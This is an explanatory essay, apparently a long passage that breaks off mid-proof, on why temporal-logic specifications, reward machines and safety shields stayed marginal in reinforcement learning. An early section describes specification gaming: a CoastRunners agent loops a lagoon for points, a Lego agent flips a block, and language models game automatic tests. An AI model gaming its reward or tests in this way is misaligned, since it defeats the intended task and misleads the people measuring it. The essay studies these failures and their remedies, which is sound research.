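# Why formal reward specification stayed marginal in mainstream reinforcement learning

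## How a reinforcement learning agent is told what to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. The reward is a number, and somebody has to decide how to calculate it. Usually a programmer writes a short piece of code to do this. In other cases, a second model learns from people's judgements how to calculate the reward, or an automatic test computes it from the agent's finished work.

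Since the 2010s, a smaller group of researchers has taken a stricter approach. They write down wanted or forbidden behaviour as a formal specification, a statement in a language with exact mathematical meaning, and derive from it what the agent should learn or may do. These languages come from software and hardware verification. Amir Pnueli proposed the best known, linear temporal logic, in 1977 as a way to reason about computer programs. Mainstream reinforcement learning researchers have adopted little of this work. The reasons matter outside the field too, because some current plans for safe AI depend on the same kind of specification.

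### States, actions and returns

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, then receives a reward and observes the new state. For a robot on a floor divided into a ten-by-ten grid, the state is the cell it stands on, the actions are moves in the four compass directions, and the reward might be 1 for arriving at a charging dock and 0 for every other move.

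The standard model of such an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S and A are the sets of states and actions. The function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current step, not on what happened before it.

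A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: for each state it gives the probability of each action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from step t onwards is the discounted sum of rewards:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + γ³·r_(t+3) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps later counts for 0.9³, or 0.729. Discounting therefore favours policies that reach the dock sooner. A γ below 1 also keeps the total finite when rewards never end. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

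The Markov assumption lets Q-learning, a textbook algorithm, work without a record of earlier steps. In its simplest form, the algorithm keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, which makes 400 entries for the robot. Each entry estimates the return that follows from taking that action in that state. After every step, the algorithm moves one entry a little towards r + γ·max q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. If the reward also depended on something that happened fifty steps earlier, a single entry would average over situations that call for different actions.

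### A number in place of a goal

Reinforcement learning is founded on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that whatever people mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising an expected sum of rewards. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, call the reward function the de facto standard for specifying behaviour. This function is an ordinary program. As Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, artificial agents have no inborn sense of reward, so someone must write the code, which the agent then usually receives as a black box that returns numbers.

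A plausible program can go badly wrong. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the classic case, which involves the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and used it as the reward. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it circled, repeatedly knocking over three targets and timing its loop to when they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

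Specification gaming, also commonly called reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by April 2020, and newer examples involve language models that learn from automatic tests. In one older example, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but the reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the red block upside down.

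Krakovna and colleagues blame the reward rather than the learning algorithm, which did what it was built to do. They say the problem may grow as algorithms improve, since a strong learner can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. They fix the Lego task's reward by listing more conditions: the bottom face is high, the top face is above it, and the block lines up with the blue one. They also warn that it is easy to leave a condition out. A formal language makes each condition exact, but it can't supply one that nobody thought of.

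### Propositions and temporal logic

Formal specifications start from propositions, which are statements about the environment that are either true or false, such as "the red block is on the blue block" or "the boat has crossed the finish line". A labelling function takes the environment's state (or, in some versions, the whole step) and returns the set of propositions that are true there. Applying it throughout a run produces a sequence of these sets, called a trace, and the specification concerns only the trace.

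Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time, four of which are used most often.

| Operator | Symbol | Everyday sentence | Condition on the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | G | The front door is always locked. | true at every step from now on |
| eventually | F | The parcel eventually arrives. | true now or at some later step |
| next | X | At the next tick of the clock, the light is green. | true one step from now |
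| until | U | The baby sleeps until the phone rings. | the first fact holds at every step before the second becomes true |

In everyday English the phone might never ring. LTL's "until" is stricter, and the second fact must at some point come true.

Yang and colleagues translate three standard control exercises into this notation. Balancing a pole on a moving cart is G up, meaning the pole is always up. Driving an underpowered car out of a valley is F goal. Swinging up a pendulum and holding it there is F G up, or "eventually always up". The order of the operators matters, because G F up would require only that the pendulum comes up again and again, and a pendulum that kept spinning would satisfy it. The agent's objective is then to maximise the probability that its run satisfies the formula.

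For CoastRunners, the obvious candidate is F finish, which means that the boat eventually finishes. A boat that circles the lagoon forever violates this formula, however many targets it hits. But the formula does not account for speed, so a boat that drifts over the line after an hour satisfies it as well as the winner does.

"Always" and "eventually" also differ in whether a failure can be seen when it happens. Leaving the front door unlocked immediately breaks the rule that it must always be locked, but however long a parcel takes, it could still eventually arrive. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a safety specification as one where every violation occurs after finitely many steps and nothing that happens later can repair it. Its examples require that the water level in a tank never fall below one litre, and that a valve stay open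 for at least three seconds whenever it opens.

### Why "A, then B" needs memory

Suppose the robot on its 100 cells should fetch an item at cell A and then another at cell B, which is written in LTL as F(A and F B). A reward that depends only on the current step can't express this task, because the move onto B has the same starting cell, action and arrival cell whether or not the robot has been to A. The function r(s, a, s′) must return one number for both cases, so it either rewards robots that skipped A or rewards none. Adding a separate reward for each arrival at A doesn't help, since the robot can then collect it repeatedly by stepping off A and back on, much like the boat in the lagoon.

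The policy has the same problem. Suppose A is at the western end of a corridor, B is at the eastern end, and the robot starts between them and must visit A before B. In the middle cell, it should go west before it has visited A and east afterward, but a policy based only on the current cell can't distinguish the two cases.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward function can capture certain tasks in certain environments, whether the task is stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one of the states. Two policies do this. Any reward that makes both of them optimal makes either action optimal in either state, so the two unwanted policies, which repeat one action in both states,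 are also optimal.

Such cases aren't isolated. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of a small environment, typically one with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there was at least one set that no reward could express. They also gave an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), three other papers have worked out necessary and sufficient conditions for particular kinds of task.

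The theorem counts less against scalar rewards than it may seem to, because it holds the state fixed. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) considers a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet had it. If the state omits the outstanding order, the robot may learn never to make coffee or always to make it, depending on how often people ask and how much effort making it takes. Adding a variable that records whether an order is outstanding makes the reward Markov again. Gaon and Brafman hold that such a repair is possible in all but pathological cases, and they trace methods for it back to work by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove in 1996. A programmer can add such a variable by hand without using formal logic, so expressive power alone is a weak argument for formal specifications. The better argument is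 that software can work out the necessary memory from the specification.

### Automata and the product state

The memory is an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one step at a time. It begins in a starting state, moves between states according to a transition table, and accepts the trace if it finishes in one of a set of accepting states. Three states are enough for "A, then B".

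| Automaton state | Robot reaches A | Robot reaches B | Robot reaches another cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0: nothing fetched yet | q1 | q0 | q0 |
| q1: A fetched | q1 | q2 | q1 |
| q2: A and then B fetched (accepting) | q2 | q2 | q2 |

A product state pairs the environment's state with the automaton's state. With 100 cells and three automaton states, there are 100 × 3 = 300 product states. The middle cell of the corridor now appears three times, so the policy can send the robot west in (middle, q0) and east in (middle, q1). A reward of 1 for the move from q1 to q2, and 0 otherwise, depends only on the current step in the product space. The robot's movement across the floor follows the same probabilities as before, so the probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) is p(s′ | s, a) if q′ is the automaton state the table gives, and zero for any other q′. Q-learning runs on the product states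 without modification, but its table has 1,200 entries instead of 400.

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, describe a busier grid where the agent must visit a pickaxe and a gem in either order before it reaches a door, and must never touch lava. The automaton for this task needs four states for the combinations of items, plus one for success and one for failure. The number of combinations doubles with each added item. Ten items in any order require 1,024 memory states, or 102,400 product states on the 100-cell floor. Ten hand-written flags would produce the same growth, because it comes from the task.

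Umili and colleagues note that every formula in the version of LTL that covers finite runs can be translated into an equivalent automaton, whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula but is often quite small in practice. This translation remains standard, and it is not used only for rewards. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) applies it to environments where the effect of an action, rather than its reward, depends on the past.

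All of this requires a labelling function that works. For the robot on the floor, labelling is trivial because the cell number determines whether the robot is at A. In the grid of Umili and colleagues, the agent sees only an image, so the labelling function has to recognise the pickaxe in it before the automaton can change state. They observe that the large majority of work on temporal specifications assumes that the propositions are perfectly observable. In a real Lego task, "red on blue" is a one-line formula, but deciding from camera images whether it is true is a hard perception problem. An agent can also satisfy the formula by causing the labelling function to give the wrong label, so even an exact specification can be gamed.

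### Three uses of one specification

Engineers can use a formal specification at different points in the learning loop. Some methods express the objective in temporal logic and generate rewards from the formula, so the agent earns rewards by satisfying it. Reward machines, which are automata that output rewards, give the learner access to the task's structure, so it can treat "get the coffee" and "deliver it" as separate stages. Shields block or replace any action that could lead to a violation of a safety specification.

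These uses have different requirements. Generating rewards requires a labelling function and the product state, but can leave the learning algorithm unchanged. Exposing structure helps only if the algorithm exploits it. A shield also needs an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that is accurate enough to show which actions are dangerous. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield from that model and the safety specification before learning starts, and they leave the reward unchanged. A shield could have kept the CoastRunners boat from ramming its rivals, but the boat would still have earned more reward by circling the lagoon than by finishing the race.

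## How much of the field uses formal specifications, and what its researchers are rewarded for

By 2018 researchers had published working versions of both shields and reward machines. Whether the field has neglected them since then depends on whether neglect means a lack of recognition or a lack of use. "Marginal" here means that people who set up a reinforcement learning problem do not ordinarily write a formal specification, and their colleagues do not expect one. A method can be marginal in this sense even if conferences welcome papers about it and it collects hundreds of citations and wins a prize.

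### The default in practice

Most state-of-the-art methods accept only a reward signal as a description of the desired outcome, according to *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, 2023), a University of Pennsylvania doctoral thesis about learning from logical specifications instead. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) treats reward functions and demonstrations as the conventional ways to tell a robot what to do. A demonstration is a recording of the task done properly, which the robot learns to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Yu, Ye and Zhuo, 2023), a survey of the use of logic in reinforcement learning, reports that experts usually write the rewards by hand.

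These researchers all study alternatives to plain rewards, and their introductions have to point to a gap. This may lead them to exaggerate how badly rewards perform. They have less reason to overlook people who already use formal specifications, because a long list of users would help their case.

There is little evidence that formal specifications are used outside research. Manganaris and colleagues call formal methods indispensable for complex hardware and software, but write about their potential and promise for learned robot policies. Jothimurugan notes that researchers can verify neural network controllers only over short horizons, which makes reinforcement learning impractical for safety-critical systems. According to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 preprint, shields typically require knowledge of the environment that is seldom available in practice.

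Liao, in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Rewards*, describes one test in which a physical robot learned from a temporal logic reward to carry toast to a toaster's slot and open its gripper there. This was a research demonstration, and someone still had to tune the weight of each part of the formula by hand.

### Citations and conference papers

Citation counts give a more favourable picture. The database AMiner lists 692 citations for the paper in which Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields, while another database, Scinapse, lists 321. Neither count is dated, so part of the gap may only reflect when each database last updated its total. Scinapse also files the paper under electromagnetic shielding, geology and petrology, presumably because software matched the word "shielding". Together, the two figures support little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

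A citation also shows only that somebody mentioned a paper. A paper that mentions shielding once under related work adds one citation, the same as a paper about building a shield and running it for a year. Several hundred citations could come from broad influence across reinforcement learning, or from a small, productive group whose members cite the founding paper each time they publish.

Mainstream conferences have accepted work on formal specifications, so rejection by reviewers can't by itself explain why the approach stayed marginal. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues presented reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, in 2018. NeurIPS, another of them, accepted a paper on reward machines for noisy and uncertain environments in 2024, according to the publication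 list in dblp's *Rodrigo Toro Icarte*. AAAI, which covers artificial intelligence in general, published the shielding paper in 2018. Alshiekh and colleagues gave that paper two keywords, "Reinforcement Learning" and "Formal Methods", so they evidently saw no need to hide the idea's origin in formal methods.

A paper on probabilistic logic shields also won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI, another general conference, according to AIhub's *Safe reinforcement learning via probabilistic logic shields* (2023). *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) discusses the method's advantages and drawbacks in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine read by computer scientists of every specialism.

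However, a list of successes can't be used to calculate a rate, because it leaves out the papers that reviewers rejected and the far larger number of reinforcement learning papers that contain no specification. Reports of growth have a similar limitation. Yu and colleagues report rapidly growing interest in combining logic with reinforcement learning, and Liao observes that the combination of temporal logic and reinforcement learning drew attention only within the past decade, although both subjects are much older. This literature could still be a shrinking share of reinforcement learning research if the field as a whole is growing faster.

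### The survey and the tutorial of 2026

Two recent works show how far the research has consolidated. The first is a survey by Manganaris and colleagues at Purdue University. They divide the research on robots into methods that use a specification while a policy is learning and methods that check a finished policy against one. To their knowledge, no earlier survey had covered both for policies based on deep learning. One survey from 2019 covered formal methods for autonomous robots before deep learning became prominent in robotics, and another from the same year covered controllers that engineers derive by optimisation, without learning. Other surveys each covered a single technique. A roboticist who wanted an overview had to assemble it from several literatures, each with its own vocabulary.

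Manganaris and colleagues begin with the "bitter lesson", a phrase from a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. The lesson is that methods which scale with data and computing power tend to beat methods into which people build their own knowledge. This is a weaker objection to formal specifications than it first appears. People write specifications by hand, but they also write reward functions by hand, and the field still uses those. The rule "never touch lava" states what its author wants but not how to walk around the lava, so an agent can still learn that from data. Sutton's argument applies better to a hand-built model of the environment, of the kind a shield needs. Manganaris and colleagues instead argue that the complexity which made learned policies capable also makes people unable to trust them, and that this increases the need for specifications.

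The second work is a tutorial held on 26 May 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. In *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) promise that participants will learn how to turn a safety requirement into a monitor, combine it with a Markov decision process and train a policy behind a shield. The running example is a miniature Pac-Man. The agent receives +100 when it collects the food and −1 at every other step, so a run that reaches the food on the thirtieth step earns 100 − 29 = 71. The reward has no term for the ghost, which is covered by a separate safety property, "avoid the ghost".

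So even in a tutorial by specialists in formal methods, an ordinary scalar reward sets the goal, and logic limits how the agent may pursue it. Other researchers would probably accept this more easily than replacing rewards entirely, because they can keep their existing reward code.

The open research questions Goodall and colleagues list include how to prove compliance when the controller is a neural network and the dynamics are complex, and whether any guarantee is possible when the dynamics are truly unknown. Many applications of reinforcement learning involve both difficulties, since, as Jothimurugan points out, the technique is practical for robots because it can learn without an explicit model.

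### A guarantee or a score

If conferences accept papers about formal specifications, the main deterrent to writing them must be something other than rejection. Researchers may get less recognition for a mathematical guarantee than for an improved score, because readers find guarantees hard to compare.

| Work | What holds | Under what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2018 | Learning converges to an optimal policy | The learner keeps a table with an entry for every case |
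| Alshiekh and colleagues | The agent does not violate the safety specification | The abstraction shows correctly which actions are dangerous |
| *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | The agent meets a limit on the probability of reaching unsafe states | The engineer knows the dynamics that matter for safety |
| *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | The agent satisfies the specification even in the worst case | The engineer can supply a set of possible transition probabilities |

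These results cannot be ranked on a common scale. The robust method requires less knowledge than the probabilistic one, but a shield designed for the worst case may also forbid more actions, so the better choice depends on the application. Benchmark scores are easier to compare, because a success rate of 90 percent is better than one of 80 percent on the same task. This has helped to make them a publication standard.

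Jothimurugan lists the lack of a common theoretical framework among the main obstacles to learning from specifications. Some existing guarantees cover only runs of a known finite length. Others apply only if the best policy satisfies the specification with probability one, or if the learner already knows something about the environment, such as its smallest non-zero transition probability. Researchers had also proposed several translations from specifications to rewards without any formal account of which were meaningful. A reviewer may have to work through two proofs to tell whether a new guarantee improves on an old one.

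According to the AIhub article on the prize-winning shields work, safety is hard to measure, unlike accuracy, and it feels awkward to state that 99 out of 100 journeys are safe. Researchers are used to counting correct answers, but a count of good runs cannot establish that a safety property always holds.

Researchers who work on formal specifications respond by reporting scores as well. In the thesis, Jothimurugan first proves that there are inherent limits to the guarantees anyone can obtain when learning from temporal specifications, then presents algorithms with state-of-the-art performance. The evidence for that performance is a set of learning curves, the standard graph in machine learning papers. These plot the estimated probability of satisfying the specification, instead of the usual total reward, against the number of training samples. In one set of experiments, Jothimurugan ran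 each method five times, discarded the best and worst runs, and averaged the other three. The tasks include navigating through nine and sixteen rooms and controlling a simulated robotic arm.

Researchers who work on shields have drawn the same conclusion about their audience. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding Under Partial Observability* argues that for shields to be adopted, the agent must perform well as well as safely. It therefore connects shields more closely to the best deep reinforcement learning methods and includes a large experimental study in environments where rewards are rare. Class Central's outline of a talk on reward machines, *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, follows a similar pattern. It lists comparisons with ordinary Q-learning and with several hierarchical methods, which split a task into smaller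 ones, and has an item near the beginning called "Toy Problem Disclaimer".

The pressure to adapt appears to fall mostly on formal methods researchers. They add learning curves when they want machine learning readers, while a machine learning researcher with a strong learning curve can usually publish it without a proof or a specification. This is only suggestive evidence that career incentives shape the work, because researchers with no career motive would also run such experiments to find out whether their methods work.

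Technical difficulties could also explain why formal specification stayed marginal, whatever researchers are rewarded for. Research on inferring reward machines tends to assume error-free labelling, which Yu and colleagues point out is hard to obtain in practice. According to *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, researchers often obtain strict guarantees through linear programming, an optimisation technique that limits how large a problem they can handle. Jothimurugan notes that the number of training samples needed rises rapidly with the size of the specification. An engineer at a company that publishes nothing would face all three difficulties. Showing that incentives matter in their own right would require cases where researchers ignored a specification that was easy to write and clearly useful.

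### Training in two fields

Whoever writes a specification needs some practice in logic. Manganaris and colleagues give an example about a robot in an office building. It must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room whenever that room is occupied, and visit the break room at least once. In the notation introduced earlier, the whole requirement fits on one line:

(G F office1) and (G F office2) and G(occupied → not conference) and (F breakroom)

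The arrow means "implies". The brackets after the third G are easy to overlook. Without them, by the usual conventions, that part means "if the conference room is occupied for ever, then the robot is not in it at the first step". Any run in which the room is free even once would satisfy this, including one in which the robot later walks into a meeting. A programmer who has never studied temporal logic could easily make this mistake, and the software would accept the formula.

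Machine learning researchers have comparable skills that people trained in logic have to learn, such as knowing why a training run has failed to converge. Jothimurugan's thesis acknowledgements describe learning them with help from two mentors, which researchers rarely record first-hand. Jothimurugan thanks the thesis supervisor, Rajeev Alur, for "the confidence to pursue research in this interdisciplinary area" despite a background mainly in formal methods, and Osbert Bastani for teaching a great deal about reinforcement learning. Goodall and colleagues assume little knowledge of either field, so their tutorial explains the basic loop of actions and rewards and the basics of temporal logic before it reaches shields.

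The founders whose careers are easy to trace had backgrounds in logic. McIlraith, who co-wrote the first reward machine paper, wrote a 1997 doctoral thesis on a formal account of diagnostic problem solving. Bettina Könighofer, one of the founders of shielding, received a doctorate from Graz University of Technology in 2020 under Roderick Bloem, who co-wrote the shielding paper, according to Scala Workshop's profile *Bettina Könighofer*.

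The same origin shaped the early methods. Liao recounts that the first studies grew out of system modelling and control, so researchers naturally assumed that the engineer already knew the environment's transition probabilities. When they dropped this assumption, they at first still treated the problem as probabilistic model checking, in which software computes how likely a system is to satisfy a formula. They next estimated a model from data and applied much the same techniques to it. To a reinforcement learning researcher, a method that starts from known probabilities leaves out the problem the field exists to solve. Later work dropped the model, but by then the two communities had different ideas of a typical problem.

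This history fits the view that researchers' training keeps the fields apart, but a handful of careers can't establish it. Acknowledgements and professional profiles don't show who looked at the second field, found it too much work and stayed in their own.

### Jobs, funding and tools

The same biographies show that universities, research funders and some companies do pay people who work in this area. Könighofer led a group on trusted AI at Lamarr Security Research before joining the Graz faculty in 2023, where she is now an assistant professor of "Formal Methods and Machine Learning". McIlraith has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at the Vector Institute, a machine learning research centre in Toronto, since 2019, and was a visiting consulting professor at Samsung's research laboratory in Canada from 2019 to 2021. Yu and colleagues acknowledge Chinese national, provincial and university grants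 and support from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. Jothimurugan completed several internships in industry.

None of this establishes that a company wanted formal specifications for its products. Samsung may have valued McIlraith's wider expertise in automated reasoning, and Meituan supported a survey. A few successful careers also don't establish how many jobs exist for people with this training compared with other machine learning researchers. If there are far fewer, a student choosing between the fields has a good reason to choose other machine learning research, whatever the merits of the methods. This incentive is plausible, but it remains a conjecture without hiring figures.

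Researchers in this area can also work on other topics. Toro Icarte's dblp list includes a second paper from 2024, at ICML, on the surprising effectiveness of reinforcement learning for sequential recommendation, and a 2025 preprint on how properties of training data help models generalise. Neither title mentions reward machines. A single publication list is weak evidence of motives, but it shows that someone with this background can publish on other topics at a leading conference.

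The software comes largely from the people who invent the methods. Goodall and colleagues built an open-source library, MASA-Safe-RL, and use it throughout their tutorial. Liao mentions an online toolbox called SPECTRL, which lets a user state a temporal requirement and train an agent on it. SPECTRL is also the name of the specification language in Jothimurugan's thesis. Research groups depend on students who graduate and grants that end, so someone who builds a product on their code risks it going unmaintained. This too is an inference from who wrote the tools, and a small group can maintain a library for many years.

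The designers of these tools have tried to make switching easier. Goodall and colleagues made their library work with Gymnasium, a standard interface through which a learning program sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards. The common recipe that Jothimurugan describes also works with an off-the-shelf algorithm, which learns on the product states. A user can therefore keep most of the existing code, but still has to supply the specification, the labelling function and, for many shields, the model.

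## Temporal logic as the objective

The most direct use of a formal specification is to generate the agent's rewards from a temporal logic formula. Researchers have developed this idea for more than a decade, and some of their agents can now satisfy formulas they never saw in training. Theorists have also proved that, for most kinds of formula, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a fixed amount of experience. This limit is an obvious possible technical reason for the low uptake.

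### From known to unknown environments

Pnueli proposed LTL for reasoning about existing programs. Control researchers later used it to compute a controller from a formula, which they call reactive synthesis. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a well-developed theory of synthesis for Markov decision processes, with supporting software tools. A synthesis algorithm finds the policy most likely to satisfy the formula but, like the early methods Liao describes, it needs every transition probability in advance. The designer of a delivery robot, for example, would have to know how often its wheels slip on each kind of floor.

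In two papers from 2014, the agent learned about its environment by trial. Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, had the agent build a model of the environment from its observations and revise its policy as the model improved. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, derived a reward function from the automaton for the formula, so that standard learning techniques could find a policy. They proved that their method finds a policy that satisfies the formula with probability one, if such a policy exists. When none exists, their only evidence that the results were reasonable was a case study in traffic control.

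In 2019, Hahn et al. and Hasanbeig et al. published further learning methods for LTL. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang et al. (2019) designed rewards and discount factors that let the agent learn without estimating the transition probabilities. They proved that a suitable algorithm converges to a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, and illustrated the method on two motion-planning problems.

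### From formula to policy

Alur and colleagues found that most papers follow the same procedure. The pendulum task from the first section, F G up ("eventually always upright"), illustrates it.

Software first translates the formula into an automaton. The automaton for "A, then B" could stop and accept once the robot had reached both cells, but keeping the pendulum upright for any finite time doesn't prove that it will stay up forever. A Büchi automaton therefore reads an infinite trace, and accepts if it visits an accepting state infinitely often.

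A deterministic Büchi automaton can't express F G up, which requires that the pendulum eventually stay upright forever. If one could, it would have to enter an accepting state whenever the pendulum was held upright for long enough. The pendulum could then drop after each such visit and be held upright until the next, forever. The automaton would accept this run because it visits accepting states infinitely often, even though the pendulum keeps falling and so violates F G up.

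Most recent methods instead use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which allows a free choice only at special jumps. For F G up, taking the jump commits the agent to the pendulum staying upright from then on.

| Automaton state | Pendulum upright | Pendulum not upright | Reward per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0: not yet committed | stay in q0, or jump to q1 | stay in q0 | 0 |
| q1: committed (accepting) | stay in q1 | go to q2 | 1 |
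| q2: failed | stay in q2 | stay in q2 | 0 |

The agent's reward depends on when it jumps. Suppose the pendulum is upright from step 40 to step 55, falls, and is upright for good from step 90. The run satisfies the formula, but an agent that jumps at step 40 collects rewards only until step 55, while one that waits until step 90 collects a reward at every later step. The learning algorithm treats the jump as another action and has to learn when to take it.

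The next step is to form product states, as for the robot that fetches from A and then B. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) points out that the program doesn't need to list these states in advance. It updates the automaton state after each step, based on which propositions are then true.

The agent then earns 1 for each visit to an accepting state, and here the discount factor causes trouble. Suppose a hard swing gets the pendulum upright for good after 5 steps in 60 percent of runs, and never in the rest, while a gentle swing always succeeds but takes 20 steps. With γ = 0.9, an endless stream of rewards is worth 10 from the moment it starts:

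hard swing: 0.6 × 0.9⁵ × 10 ≈ 3.5

gentle swing: 0.9²⁰ × 10 ≈ 1.2

When γ is below about 0.967, the agent prefers the hard swing, which is much less likely to satisfy the formula. At γ = 0.99 it prefers the gentle swing, which has a value of about 82, compared with 57 for the hard one. If the gentle swing took 200 steps, the preference would switch only at about 0.997. The right discount factor thus depends on facts about the environment that the agent has yet to learn. Yang and colleagues make the same point about the methods of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues, in which a setting that yields the optimal policy exists but depends on the transition probabilities.

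Eventual discounting, a later remedy by Voloshin and colleagues, discounts only the visits to accepting states and ignores the steps between them. Both swings then start their stream of rewards undiscounted, and the gentle one wins by 10 to 6. Jackermeier and Abate derive a bound on what can still go wrong. The reward-maximising policy's probability of satisfying the formula falls short of the best possible by at most

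2 · ln(1/γ) · O

where O is the highest number of accepting visits that any policy makes, on average, in runs that fail. For F G up this can be a weak bound. If some policy balances the pendulum for 1,000 steps on average before dropping it, O is at least 1,000. With γ = 0.99 the bound is then at least 20, which is no information about a probability. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take a γ of about 0.99995.

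Jackermeier and Abate set out this guarantee but choose not to use it. Eventual discounting gives the same return to a policy that reaches a goal in ten steps as to one that takes a thousand, and they consider efficiency important in practice. They therefore discount every step and accept that the resulting policy may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

### How large the automaton can get

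The automaton for F G up has three states, but for a formula of size n, the standard translation produces a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton with up to 2^(2^O(n)) states, according to *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017). If the constant factor in O(n) were 1, a formula of size 3 could need 256 states, one of size 4 could need 65,536, and one of size 5 about 4.3 billion.

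Better software can't remove this growth, because the translation is already optimal up to such constants. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) gives a single method that produces several kinds of automaton at their optimal sizes. Automata with unrestricted free choices need only single-exponential size, 2^O(n), but they are hard for a learner to use because the right choice now may depend on what the environment does later.

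A task with twelve goals in a fixed order needs an automaton with only thirteen states, one for each number of goals reached so far. The automaton grows faster when the task involves counting or collecting items in any order. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) tests a counting task on a ten-by-ten grid, where the agent must run one errand some number of times and then a second errand the same number of times. No finite automaton can express this task for every number, because it would need unlimited memory to count. When each errand was capped at 15 repetitions, the automaton had 137 states.

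Their own method replaces the automaton with a neural network that reads the history of the run so far and predicts whether the agent will satisfy the specification. The policy receives the network's internal features instead of an automaton state. On the counting task, four of five training runs reached nine repetitions of each errand and the fifth got stuck at one, while a competing method with the 137-state automaton averaged two. On a simulated four-legged robot with an LTL formula over six propositions, the method's average reward was 25 percent higher than the same competitor's, but it learned more slowly.

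Brozovich and colleagues proved that the learned features can replace the automaton state if the predictions are accurate and different automaton states lead to different chances of success. In the robot tasks, a simple classifier could recover the automaton state from the features more than 99 percent of the time. But an engineer loses the automaton's exact record of progress and still needs a way to check each finished run against the specification.

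### What no algorithm can promise

Large automata are a computational obstacle. Yang and colleagues identified a separate one by asking how much experience an agent needs before anyone can be confident in its policy. This obstacle remains even when the automaton has only two or three states and computation is unlimited.

Their standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of steps it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the guarantee must hold in every environment.

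By the theorem, an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Upright now and at the next step" is finitary. F goal is not, because a run that hasn't reached the goal after a million steps may still reach it. G up is not finitary either, because a pendulum that has stayed up so far may still fall. Nor is F G up, because no finite number of steps can confirm it or rule it out.

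The proof uses two environments that look alike. The agent starts in state g and should eventually reach state h, so the formula is F h. State q is a dead end.

| | Action 1 in state g | Action 2 in state g |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | to h with probability p, otherwise stay in g | to q with probability p, otherwise stay in g |
| Environment 2 | to q with probability p, otherwise stay in g | to h with probability p, otherwise stay in g |

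In either environment, the agent can reach h with certainty by repeating the right action. But until it has seen at least one move out of g, it has no evidence about which action that is, and can only guess. The probability of seeing such a move within N steps is at most

1 − (1 − p)^N

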